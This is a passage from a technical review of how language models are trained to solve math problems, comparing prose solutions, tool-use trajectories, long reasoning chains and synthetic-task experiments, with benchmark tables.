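| 13B | Llama 2, fine-tuned on human solutions | 22.3 | 46.3 | 35.8 | 58.6 | 75.0 |
| 13B | WizardMath | 28.4 | 64.3 | 46.7 | 65.8 | 79.7 |
| 13B | Code Llama, prompted for programs | 39.0 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 65.3 | 86.0 |
| 13B | ToRA | 57.3 | 72.9 | 47.2 | 77.2 | 91.3 |
| 13B | ToRA-Code | 60.5 | 75.7 | 65.4 | 81.4 | 92.5 |
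| 34B | Code Llama, prompted for programs | 49.4 | 71.0 | 63.1 | 72.4 | 91.5 |
| 34B | ToRA-Code | 63.7 | 80.5 | 70.5 | 84.2 | 93.3 |
| 70B | Llama 2, prompted for prose | 36.0 | 73.6 | 57.5 | 76.0 | 92.4 |
| 70B | Llama 2, fine-tuned on human solutions | 39.0 | 64.0 | 53.0 | 71.3 | 84.8 |
| 70B | WizardMath | 50.3 | 80.0 | 49.8 | 76.2 | 86.2 |
| 70B | Llama 2, prompted for programs | 50.0 | 74.6 | 59.5 | 71.9 | 92.8 |
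| 70B | ToRA | 67.2 | 82.7 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 93.8 |

Gou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on written solutions makes a model worse at unfamiliar problems, while ToRA generalises well. Their 70-billion-parameter results support this best. On TabMWP, WizardMath scores 49.8%, compared with 57.5% for Llama 2, the model it was built from, and 74.0% for ToRA. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the 15,000 human solutions in GSM8K and MATH lowered its SVAMP score from 73.6% to 64.0%, and also lowered its scores on three of the other four test sets of unfamiliar problems.

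The smaller models fit the conclusion less well. At 7 and 13 billion parameters, WizardMath beats Llama 2 on TabMWP by about seven points. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on human solutions raised four of the five columns. ToRA-13B leads WizardMath on TabMWP by only half a point. The original Llama 2 models also had worked examples in their prompts, while the fine-tuned models saw only the problem, which may account for some of the apparent losses. (It can't account for ToRA's lead over WizardMath, since neither had examples.)

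WizardMath has no interpreter, so a fairer control for ToRA-Code is Code Llama, the model it was fine-tuned from, prompted to write programs. On TabMWP, ToRA-Code-7B scores 51.6% and the prompted Code Llama scores 47.3%. At 13 billion parameters, ToRA-Code scores 65.4% and Code Llama 59.5%. Most of ToRA-Code's accuracy on table problems was therefore available without training on trajectories. Writing programs also helped GPT-4 without fine-tuning, raising its TabMWP score from 67.1% when it reasoned in prose to 95.9%.

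At these two sizes, fine-tuning helped ToRA-Code most on GSM-Hard, the set closest to GSM8K, where the model beat the prompted control by more than 21 points. Fine-tuning helped least on TabMWP, which has a new kind of input. The 70-billion-parameter ToRA is the exception, with a gain of 14.5 points on TabMWP.

### MathCoder, and one model with two scores

Wang and colleagues tested MathCoder on SVAMP, Mathematics and SimulEq, but did not include a prompted-program control. Yue and colleagues tested Code Llama that way on the same three sets, along with their own MAmmoTH models. The two papers report identical scores for WizardMath, so it is reasonable to combine their results. Each cell gives accuracy on SVAMP, Mathematics and SimulEq, in that order.

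| Model | 7B | 13B | 34B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 36.1 / 9.3 / 12.8 | 51.9 / 14.1 / 14.9 | – | 71.8 / 17.1 / 37.9 |
| Code Llama, prompted for programs | 49.4 / 21.7 / 3.5 | 60.0 / 21.3 / 3.8 | 69.1 / 34.5 / 6.8 | – |
| MAmmoTH | 67.7 / 46.3 / 41.2 | 72.4 / 49.2 / 43.2 | – | 82.4 / 55.6 / 51.4 |
| MAmmoTH-Coder | 71.4 / 55.4 / 45.9 | 73.7 / 61.5 / 47.1 | 84.3 / 65.4 / 51.8 | – |
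| MathCoder-L | 71.5 / 46.9 / 47.5 | 76.9 / 54.7 / 62.3 | – | 84.9 / 74.4 / 77.0 |
| MathCoder-CL | 70.7 / 55.8 / 49.6 | 78.0 / 62.5 / 60.7 | 82.5 / 75.9 / 65.8 | – |

The largest MathCoder scores 57.3 points higher than the largest WizardMath on Mathematics, but it loses most of its accuracy on that set when it has to predict the output of its programs instead of running them. MAmmoTH is a better comparison because it also has an interpreter but writes each program in one pass. At 7 billion parameters, the two models are within a point of each other on Mathematics and within four on SVAMP. At 70 billion, MathCoder leads by 18.8 points on Mathematics and 25.6 on SimulEq. This is the strongest sign in the 2023 results that trajectories help on unfamiliar problems, though the training data also differed. MAmmoTH was trained on 260,000 examples from 13 datasets, more than half of them in prose.

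Part of MathCoder's out-of-domain accuracy comes from its interpolated problems. Adding them to the training set of the 34-billion-parameter model raised SVAMP from 78.6% to 82.5%, Mathematics from 71.6% to 75.9% and SimulEq from 59.3% to 65.8%, compared with a gain of 1.2 points on MATH. The new problems also made the training set larger, so their variety may not explain all of the improvement. Still, MathCoder scores slightly higher than ToRA on SVAMP at every size and with either starting model, although ToRA is well ahead on MATH.

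Wang and colleagues report that WizardMath-7B scores 36.1% on SVAMP, while Gou and colleagues report 57.3%. The most likely reason is that the prompts differed. Yue and colleagues, who also report 36.1%, put five worked examples before each question, while Gou and colleagues gave the model only the question. A model fine-tuned to answer questions without examples may do worse when the prompt includes them.

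The original Llama 2 scores about the same on SVAMP under both procedures, 34.5% with Yue and colleagues and 38.0% with Gou and colleagues. WizardMath's training on written solutions added 1.6 points by Yue and colleagues' figures and 19.3 by Gou and colleagues' figures, so whether that training seems to transfer at all depends on the procedure. MathCoder's 35-point lead over WizardMath at this size would also shrink to 14 points against WizardMath's higher score.

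### How unfamiliar the test sets are

A test counts as out-of-domain if it comes from a different dataset, but that dataset may contain much the same problems. GSM-Hard uses the same 1,319 questions as the GSM8K test with larger numbers substituted, which sometimes makes them absurd, as when Jean has 30 lollipops and eats 8,714,250 of them. Many MAWPS problems are easier than anything in GSM8K. One asks how many bottle caps remain in a jar of 87 after Rachel removes 47.

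An experiment by Yue and colleagues shows that, for a model trained on GSM8K and MATH, the problems in SVAMP and Mathematics are largely familiar in kind. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on one part of their data, then added further parts one at a time. Training on the GSM8K part alone gave 65.4% accuracy on SVAMP, and later additions changed that by no more than about two points. Accuracy on Mathematics was 20.5% after training on GSM8K and rose to 50.1% when MATH was added, higher than the 46.3% from the full collection.

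The results were different on SimulEq and on two multiple-choice sets, SAT-Math (from the American college entrance test) and MMLU-Math (the mathematical part of a broad knowledge test). With GSM8K and MATH in the training data, the model scored 28.6% on SAT-Math and 28.4% on MMLU-Math, about the same as Llama 2 before fine-tuning. Adding the AQuA part, which is also multiple-choice, raised SAT-Math from 29.3% to 42.3%, MMLU-Math from 28.7% to 43.1% and SimulEq from 17.7% to 32.7%. Some of the gain on SAT-Math and MMLU-Math probably came from practice in choosing among options, since a model that finds the right number must still give the right letter.

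### Prose, programs and both together

To compare formats, the same team also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the written solutions in their collection alone, the programs alone, or both.

| Test set | In domain? | Untrained | Written only | Programs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Yes | 14.6 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 53.6 |
| MATH | Yes | 2.5 | 9.9 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| AQuA-RAT | Yes | 30.3 | 42.2 | 28.6 | 44.5 |
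| NumGLUE | Yes | 29.9 | 37.1 | 52.7 | 61.2 |
| SVAMP | No | 34.5 | 48.5 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Mathematics | No | 6.0 | 9.5 | 46.7 | 46.3 |
| SimulEq | No | 5.0 | 17.3 | 42.0 | 41.2 |
| SAT-Math | No | 26.8 | 34.1 | 25.9 | 42.7 |
| MMLU-Math | No | 29.8 | 39.8 | 28.3 | 42.6 |

Training on programs gives higher accuracy than training on written solutions on every set that asks for a number, and lower accuracy on all three multiple-choice sets, whether or not the set is in domain. The average over the five out-of-domain sets is 29.8% for written solutions, 41.6% for programs and 48.1% for both, but the ranking of the first two depends on how many multiple-choice sets the average includes. The two halves of the training data also weren't matched, since the written half had more than twice as many examples and covered some different problems, including college topics such as abstract algebra and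 formal logic, which are hard to turn into a program.

Yue and colleagues also tested the model trained on both programs and prose with each format alone, without its usual fallback from programs to prose. When it wrote only programs, it scored 39.1% on SAT-Math and 44.6% on MMLU-Math, compared with 25.9% and 28.3% for the model trained only on programs. Training on written solutions therefore improved the results of its programs, which suggests that the fallback is not the main reason it does well. When it wrote only prose, it did no better than the model trained only on prose.

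The test procedure is one possible explanation. When a model answered a multiple-choice question without naming an option, Yue and colleagues asked it to find the closest one. A model that can only write programs may fail at this even when its program produced the right number.

### The same solutions with and without code

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude*, matched the two formats much more closely. They started from a public collection of about 600,000 written solutions to GSM8K and MATH training problems. GPT-4o rewrote each solution to do its calculations in Python while keeping the original logic. After they removed faulty rewrites, 483,000 pairs of original and rewritten solutions remained.

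They fine-tuned one copy of each starting model on the written versions, another on the tool versions, and a third on an adaptive mixture, called TATA, that steers the model towards one format or the other. Two of the six tests, GSM8K and MATH, are in domain. The other four are SVAMP, MAWPS, OlympiadBench and CollegeMath, a set of 2,818 questions from nine college textbooks. The table gives average accuracy over all six.

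| Starting model | Written only | Tools only | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.9 | 62.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.2 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.0 | 59.3 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.4 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67.5 | 71.6 | 71.7 |

Tools add between 0 and 4.1 points on average, much less than the 29-point advantage that Gou and colleagues found for trajectories over written solutions on MATH. The starting models here are much stronger than Llama 2, and the written solutions come from a good source. Two of the models have results for each test.

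| Test set | Llama 3 8B: written | Llama 3 8B: tools | Llama 3 8B: adaptive | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: written | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: tools | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.7 | 81.7 | 84.0 | 91.0 | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| MATH | 46.5 | 56.2 | 55.1 | 61.5 | 73.6 | 73.0 |
| MAWPS | 91.6 | 87.8 | 91.8 | 94.8 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| SVAMP | 81.6 | 77.8 | 82.7 | 87.9 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| CollegeMath | 30.2 | 30.5 | 34.2 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 48.3 |
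| OlympiadBench | 13.3 | 21.9 | 21.5 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 35.9 |
| Average of the last four | 54.2 | 54.5 | 57.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 | 66.9 |

The effect of using tools depends on the kind of problem, not on whether its dataset was in the training data. Tools add 9.7 and 12.1 points on MATH, and nearly as much on OlympiadBench, which neither model had trained on. On GSM8K, they lower both models' scores by two or three points. Llama 3 also loses 3.8 points on both MAWPS and SVAMP, where the arithmetic is easy and writing a program adds another chance of error. Its out-of-domain average barely changes because these losses cancel the gain on OlympiadBench.

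The comparison may underestimate the benefit of tools. Under the rewriting prompt, GPT-4o also had to fill in each program's output, so these are stitched examples, the kind Yu and colleagues found poor at teaching tool use.

To build the adaptive mixture, Xu and colleagues first measured which format suited the starting model. They showed it one training problem with its written solution, asked it to solve 100 varied problems, then repeated the test with the tool version of that solution. If the model got 52 answers right after the written example and 47 after the tool example, the written format would lead by five points for that training problem. The mixture keeps every written solution to a GSM8K problem and adds the tool version where the tool format leads by a large enough margin. For MATH it does the reverse, keeping every tool version and adding some written ones.

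The resulting Llama 3 model runs an average of 0.12 programs per problem on GSM8K and 2.33 on MATH, without being told which format to use. The measurements add little to its score, however. Llama 3 averaged 61.5% when Xu and colleagues used them to choose the added examples, and 61.0% when they kept the same proportions but chose the examples at random. Most of the benefit comes from the simple rule of using prose for GSM8K and tools for MATH.

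Training on every solution in both forms worked less well, at 58.2%, although it doubled the data. That model ran only 0.51 programs per problem on MATH, where it needed them most, and scored 48.4% there. MAmmoTH gained from mixing formats, but its prompts included a trigger phrase when it was supposed to write a program. Without such a signal, a model also has to learn which format to choose, and it can't learn that from examples that show both formats for every problem.

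### From mathematics to other kinds of reasoning

These tests all use math problems. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether math training carries over to logic, science and code. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general conversations mixed with an equal amount of math data, with either written solutions or solutions that included code, and compared the resulting models with a copy trained only on the conversations.

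Fine-tuning raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math problems, from 40.7% to 72.4% for the written version and 67.9% for the code version. Outside mathematics, both versions lost accuracy on six of eight tests. (The paper's text gives seven and eight losses, but its table has six for each.) Most changes were small, and the average over the eight tests fell by 1.2 points for the written version and about half a point for the code version. The largest drops were on WinoGrande, a test of using common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Both versions improved on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, and on ProofWriter, which tests deductions from a list of facts and rules. The two versions used different problem collections, so the smaller loss with code is weak evidence for that format.

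Among the supervised methods in the study, only training on long reasoning chains transferred consistently. These chains are written solutions, thousands of tokens long, in which the model checks its work, notices errors and tries other approaches without using tools. Zhou and colleagues tested two public models, LIMO and s1.1, both made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on very small sets of such chains. LIMO was trained on 817 mathematical problems and s1.1 on 1,000 problems, most of them mathematical. As a control, they used GPT-4o to shorten the s1.1 solutions to about 419 tokens each and fine-tuned another copy of the Qwen model on the shortened versions.

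| Test | Content | Before | LIMO | s1.1 | s1.1, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | Logical reading questions | 65.4 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 59.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 50.0 | 55.1 | 60.6 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 93.3 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 80.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic-grid puzzles | 26.4 | 44.5 | 37.0 | 21.1 |
| CRUX | Predicting what code does | 69.3 | 77.5 | 65.9 | 52.1 |
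| HumanEval | Writing code | 87.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.4 |

LIMO improved on all six tests and s1.1 on five, though the gains on HumanEval amount to one or two problems. The shortened version, which differed from s1.1 only in its solutions, declined on five. This is good evidence that the form of the solutions determines whether training on mathematics helps on other tasks.

It is less clear how the long chains help. A few hundred mathematical problems can't have taught the model much about science or logic puzzles. LIMO's answers grew from 414 tokens to 2,303 on LogiQA and from 443 to 3,990 on GPQA, so it uses far more computation on each question. Zhou and colleagues think the training switches on a "long reasoning mode" that the model then uses everywhere. Training on the shortened solutions instead cut LogiQA answers to 208 tokens. Longer answers don't always raise accuracy, though. On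 CRUX, s1.1 wrote about 14 times as much as the original model and scored lower.

In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (April 2026), Li, Xi and colleagues compared different kinds of long chain, though only on mathematics. They collected chains from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for the same 500,000 or so problems and kept only chains with correct answers. They fine-tuned four models on each set and tested them on five competition-level benchmarks. All four models averaged higher when trained on the gpt-oss chains. The difference was about five points for three of them and 21 for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 50.5% with the gpt-oss chains and 29.5% with the DeepSeek-R1 chains.

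Models trained on DeepSeek-R1 chains imitated them more closely than models trained on gpt-oss chains did, with a training loss of 0.2 to 0.3 compared with about 0.6, but they solved fewer new problems. Li and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the chains. They had another model label every step and found that 33.3% of DeepSeek-R1's steps proposed a new idea or approach, compared with 22.5% of gpt-oss's. DeepSeek-R1 often proposed several ideas in a row without pursuing any of them. The models trained on its chains learned to do the same, and sometimes returned to approaches they had already abandoned.

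Li and colleagues dropped the fifth of the DeepSeek-R1 chains that branched most, measured by the share of steps containing words such as "Perhaps" or "Alternatively". The average score of Qwen3-8B rose from 57.4% to 59.4%, which suggests that branching does harm. But the model reached 62.7% with the gpt-oss chains, so branching explains only part of the difference. Dropping the longest fifth instead lowered the score to 54.5%. The longest chains probably belong to the hardest problems, which a model can learn from only if the training data includes full solutions.

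## Experiments on artificial tasks

Real mathematical problems are hard to control in an experiment because length and difficulty tend to rise together, and a test problem may have appeared in a model's pretraining text. Several groups have therefore trained models on problems that a program generates. The program can also write a correct solution, so researchers can check every line a model produces and find its first mistake. They can raise the difficulty by a set amount, such as by adding a digit to a multiplication. If they train a model from scratch, they also know exactly what was in its training data.

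The models in these experiments have no code interpreter, so they write each solution in one pass. The training text may contain only the answer, the answer with its steps, or the answer with its steps and some mistakes. A solution that makes a mistake and then corrects it resembles a tool-use trajectory whose second round fixes the first, except that the model has to notice the mistake without an interpreter's help.

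### Multiplication beyond the training range

A model that has learned the rule for long multiplication should be able to apply it to longer numbers than those in its training data, an ability called length generalisation. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3. One copy was fine-tuned on about 1.8 million multiplications and their answers, the largest being four digits by two or three digits by three. Another was fine-tuned on scratchpads, which write out the intermediate steps, for problems of up to three digits by two. The scratchpad for 35 × 90 multiplies 35 by 0, then by 9 (5 × 9 = 45, write 5 and carry 4; 3 × 9 + 4 = 31), and adds 0 and 3,150. Each scratchpad example takes about 250 tokens, compared with 20 for the question and answer alone.

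The copy trained on answers alone and the copy trained on scratchpads were both nearly perfect on new problems within their training range, but their accuracy collapsed on larger ones. The same happened with logic-grid puzzles and with a task of picking the numbers from a list that give the highest sum, with no two adjacent. Much longer training on multiplication made no difference. This training took 60 passes over the answer-only examples, which cost $50,000, and 40 passes over the scratchpads, which cost $40,000. The two copies had different training ranges, so the experiment doesn't show which format generalizes better to larger problems.

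In the scratchpads, more wrong values came from correct operations on already wrong numbers than from new mistakes. On four-digit by two-digit multiplication, which the scratchpad training did not include, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one error in their working. Dziri and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had memorised many products in pretraining, where products are more common than worked steps. Generated problems therefore don't fully rule out leaks when the model has already been trained on a lot of ordinary text.

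### Taking the steps away after training

A model learns from written steps in training and uses them as memory at test time. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) separated these two benefits in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, using a method they call stepwise internalisation.

The model first learns to write full solutions. For 12 × 34, the training text has the partial products 48 and 360 before the answer, 408, with the digits of each number reversed so that the units come first. Fine-tuning then continues while tokens disappear from the beginning of the working. Once s tokens have gone, the loss for a problem x with working z₁, …, zₘ and answer y is

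L = − log p(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x).

The multiplication experiments used GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters. The schedule removes eight tokens of working in each pass over the data. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 246 tokens of working, so after 31 passes none are left and the model answers directly. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Steps written out | Steps gradually removed | Answers only |
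|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 digits | 100 | 100 | 29 |
| 5 × 5 digits | 100 | 95 | 1 |
| 7 × 7 digits | 100 | 95 | 0 |
| 9 × 9 digits | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 41 | 30 | 13 |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 74 | 31 | 28 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 68 | 51 | 38 |

After training on written steps, the model kept almost all of their benefit in multiplication even when it answered without writing any, and on nine-digit numbers it answered 11 times as fast. Much less of the benefit remained on GSM8K, where Mistral kept 13 of the 30 points that written steps had added and Phi-3 kept only 3 of 46.

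Deng and colleagues trained and tested on numbers of the same length, so their 99% on nine-digit numbers is consistent with the collapse that Dziri and colleagues found. GPT-2 Small also reached a limit at eleven digits, where it could internalise only part of the working.

The training is unstable. Removing 16 tokens per pass made training fail on seven-digit numbers, and removing tokens from the end of the working did much worse than removing them from the beginning. Of two models trained on nine-digit numbers with different random seeds but otherwise identical setups, only one learned the task. A later method, *SIM-CoT* (2025), supervises each hidden step separately to make this kind of training more stable.

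*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines what the internalised model does that an answer-only model doesn't. A two-layer network got every four-digit multiplication right after stepwise internalisation, but fewer than 1% right after answer-only training. A twelve-layer network trained only on answers did no better.

The answer-only model learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit of the product first, and later the third-lowest. It never learned the four in between. With digits counted from the units, starting at zero, digit k of the product depends on the carry from below and on

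sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, summed over all i + j = k.

The units digit depends on one product, a₀b₀. Digit 3 depends directly on four products and, through carries, on six more. In the internalised model, the first layer computes products of digit pairs and stores them at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer retrieves them from there.

Bai and colleagues then trained a model to multiply without written steps. At each digit of the answer, the model also had to predict the running sum, sₖ plus the carry. This suggests that the model needs some training signal about the intermediate values, but the signal need not be text.

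Deng and colleagues cite MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model that learned from easy and hard arithmetic together and solved 95% of four-digit multiplications without writing out intermediate steps. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the failure to writing numbers in a single line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step depends only on its neighbours, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. The failure seems to come from the combination of format, data and training method, so it is weak evidence for a general limit on what such networks can learn.

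### Training on whole searches

Multiplication has a fixed procedure, but much of mathematics involves trying things that don't work. Researchers often study this with Countdown, a game in which the player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides a set of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives the example of reaching 10 from 2, 3 and 5. A search might start with 2 × 5 = 10, but adding or subtracting the unused 3 gives 13 or 7. The search backtracks and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to 11 or 1. It then backtracks again, tries 2 + 3 = 5, and reaches the target with 5 + 5 = 10.

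With four numbers, the first move has 24 choices (six pairs times four operations), the second has 12 and the third has 4, which gives 1,152 paths. A fifth number raises this to 46,080.

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of presenting such problems. They generated 500,000 four-number games and trained two copies of a 250-million-parameter model from scratch, one on only the correct path for each game and the other on the complete record of a search, including dead ends. Each record came from one of 12 simple search programs. These programs often stopped without finding an answer, so only 57% of the records ended in a solution.

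The model trained on searches solved 51.3% of new games and the model trained on correct paths solved 25.7%, although the search model's training data contained fewer correct solutions (285,000 versus 500,000). The search model had to do all its own arithmetic and made about two arithmetic errors per search.

The two copies trained for the same number of steps, but the search model trained on more text because the searches are far longer than the correct paths. It also wrote much more at test time, up to 4,096 tokens, and could try many combinations in one answer, while the other model had to find the right path on its first try.

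Gandhi and colleagues then had the search model generate new searches for its training games, kept 100,000 successful ones, and fine-tuned it on those. Three rounds of this raised accuracy by about five points, and a form of reinforcement learning raised it by about six. The improved models went somewhat beyond the searches they had copied, solving about 36% of a sample of training games on which the original search had failed and about 4% of the games that none of the 12 programs could solve. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) instead improves the examples by working the steps of a known solution into the model's own searches before fine-tuning on them.

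### One long search or many short attempts

A long search can take a lot of computation, so it is fairer to compare it with a model that makes several short attempts using the same total amount. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on Countdown and on hard Sudoku puzzles, in which only about 20 of the 81 cells are filled in.

For each game, they trained one model on records of depth-first searches, which follow a path to its end before going back, and a second, direct model on only the correct paths from those records. In Countdown, the direct model was trained on only the 285,000 games that the search had solved, so it had no more solved examples than the search model. The models were small, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku.

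In each layer of the network, n solutions of T tokens cost

n (cT + dT(T + 1)/2),

where c is the fixed cost of a token and d is the width of the network. The second term grows with the square of the length, because each token attends to all the earlier ones. By this formula, one search of 4,096 tokens costs the Countdown model about 1.4 times as much as 16 attempts of 256 tokens.

With equal compute, the direct model did better on Countdown at every budget, and the search model did better on Sudoku. The Countdown result appears to contradict the one from Gandhi and colleagues, but their direct model had only one attempt.

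The direct model's advantage depends on being able to recognise a correct answer. Qin and colleagues counted a game as solved if any of the n attempts was correct, a metric also known as pass@k. This is reasonable for Countdown, where a few lines of code can check a solution. When they took the most common answer instead, accuracy was about the same as with a single attempt. Voting may work better in ordinary mathematics, because different arguments can lead to the same final number, whereas a Countdown game often has several correct solutions that split the vote.

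Much of the search model's weakness came from the examples it was trained on. It tended to solve the same games as the depth-first program and to make a similar number of mistakes. The direct model, which had no search to copy, needed at most ten attempts for most of the games it solved. Increasing the size from 3 million to 144 million parameters improved the direct model but not the search model, which was already close to the 57% success rate of the program it imitated. In Sudoku, where the program solved 98% of puzzles, search models improved with size.

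The written searches were also more detailed than necessary. Qin and colleagues left one intermediate step out of each path, so the model had to work out one move ahead without writing it out. The new model solved 124 of 200 games, up from 102, although it failed on 19 that the original had solved. The search model then performed roughly as well as the direct one. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies also helped, but not enough to outperform the direct model.

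The depth of the search probably explains part of the difference between the games. A four-number Countdown game takes three moves, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill. To test this, Qin and colleagues joined two Countdown games so that the player had to reach one target before starting the next. The direct model's lead shrank and in some cases disappeared. Starting with ten more Sudoku cells filled in narrowed the search model's lead at 38 million parameters, but the result was unclear at 17 million.

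The two kinds of model also responded differently to reinforcement learning. The search model rose to nearly 70% on Countdown, well above the score of the program it had learned from. The direct model improved to about 41% on its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that additional attempts added little. So a format that does worse after imitation can still be the better starting point for reinforcement learning.

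### Mistakes and corrections in the training text

A search record contains many wrong turns, and the model has to learn to write all of them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested a more limited use of mistakes, with solutions that contain an error followed immediately by its correction. Their main experiments concern pretraining from scratch, not fine-tuning.

The iGSM problems imitate the structure of GSM8K without the hard arithmetic or everyday knowledge. A problem might state that each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, that each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and that the number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers. That sum is 7, because all calculations are modulo 23 to keep the numbers small. The difficult part is finding an order in which every quantity can be calculated from earlier ones.

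The typical mistake is to start on a quantity before it can be calculated. To imitate this, the program that generates the solutions names such a quantity, adds a marker that means "go back", and continues with a correct step. It does this before each step with a set probability, called the error rate. Ye and colleagues kept the number of training tokens the same, so models given solutions with errors were trained on fewer problems.

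A model trained on error-free solutions of up to 15 operations solved 99.1% of problems with 15 operations, 92.0% with 20 and 77.7% with 23. Accuracy fell much more gradually than in multiplication, perhaps because a longer iGSM solution only adds steps of the same size, while a longer multiplication also lengthens each partial product. When the training solutions had an error rate of 50%, accuracy at 23 operations rose to 93.6%.

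Such training rarely taught the model to make mistakes. At an error rate of 20%, the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even on long problems. The next step in its training text was correct four times out of five, and the errors were spread over many different quantities, so a correct step usually remained the most probable choice. Masking the errors from the loss made little difference to accuracy. Similarly, training on tool trajectories with faulty code may do little to teach the model those faults, given enough varied examples.

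Ye and colleagues also took models pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned them on solutions with errors, mostly with LoRA, a lightweight method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The table shows results at an error rate of 20%. The models in the second column had trained on problems with up to 15 operations, and those in the third on problems with up to 21. The last column averages all the tests, including easier ones.

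| Training | 23 operations | 32 operations | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining without errors | 77.7 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| Pretraining with errors | 91.6 | 91.7 | 96.2 |
| Without errors, then smallest LoRA | 63.3 | 71.9 | 85.2 |
| Without errors, then best LoRA, errors masked | 79.0 | 86.8 | 92.9 |
| Without errors, then full fine-tuning | 88.3 | 95.6 | 96.9 |

The smallest LoRA made the model worse, and the best one barely helped. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, worked well, but it used as many tokens as the original pretraining, and Ye and colleagues regard it as continued pretraining. It did no better than training on solutions with errors from the start for the same total number of tokens. They advise against relying on fine-tuning to teach correction. Their results support this for LoRA but don't show how well full fine-tuning on a small set of examples would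 work.

Detecting mistakes was much easier than correcting them. A small classifier that reads the model's internal state determined with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be calculated, even when the training data contained no errors. An earlier instalment of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), reports that some mistakes can be detected this way before the model writes its first step. Ye and colleagues used the classifier to stop the model after a suspected mistake and make it retry the step. Accuracy on problems with 23 operations rose only from about 78% to 80%, because the classifier caught only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes and a retry could improve on the previous attempt only by chance.

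Real solutions rarely come with labelled errors, so Ye and colleagues looked for a way to fake errors. Their best method takes a quantity's name from later in a correct solution, inserts it too early, and adds the marker for going back. Some of these "errors" would have been valid steps, but at a rate of 10% the average over all tests still rose from 91.8% to 95.5%. At 50% it dropped to 74.6%, so high rates of fake errors are much riskier than high rates of genuine ones.

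### From generated tasks to real mathematics

Models trained on artificial tasks copy the way their examples search, including the wasted effort, and this very likely carries over to mathematics. Li and colleagues saw the same in competition mathematics with models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains. Researchers have also tested internalised steps directly on GSM8K, where the benefit was only partial.

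It is harder to say whether the gains from corrected errors would carry over. Results with ToRA's corrected trajectories also suggest a benefit, but a stronger model wrote some of those trajectories. In iGSM, a mistake is always an attempt to calculate something too early, and the correction comes before any later step relies on the mistake. A false theorem or a misread diagram may go unnoticed for many lines, and there may be no simple way to detect it from the problem's text.

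The tasks also don't require the solver to translate a problem into mathematics. An iGSM problem states every relation the solver needs, and a Countdown player chooses from four operations. In MATH, the solver may have to remember a theorem or introduce a variable that the problem doesn't mention. Long multiplication, by contrast, is hard for these models only because they have no tools, and Ye and colleagues suggest that such arithmetic should perhaps be done with a calculator.

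Most of the networks were also tiny and trained only on the task. The models that developers fine-tune for mathematics have already been trained on a great deal of text, which may include people changing their minds partway through an argument. Ye and colleagues think such text is rare, since writers usually delete errors they notice. If so, a few thousand corrected trajectories would have to teach a largely new skill. But if the models had already picked up the skill from that text, the trajectories might only need to bring it out, and fine-tuning could work better than it did on iGSM.

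## What theory proves about steps and tools

Experiments like those on multiplication rarely establish a firm limit on what a network can do. A proof can cover every network of a given kind, but only under assumptions that real models meet approximately. The proofs about steps and tools address three questions: what a model could compute with ideal parameters, what it can learn from examples, and what it can do within a limited number of tokens.

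### What a fixed number of layers can compute

ToRA, MathCoder and nearly all other language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, using the results of the layer below. If each operation in a calculation needs the result of the previous one, how many operations the network can do in one pass depends on how many layers it has, however long the problem is.

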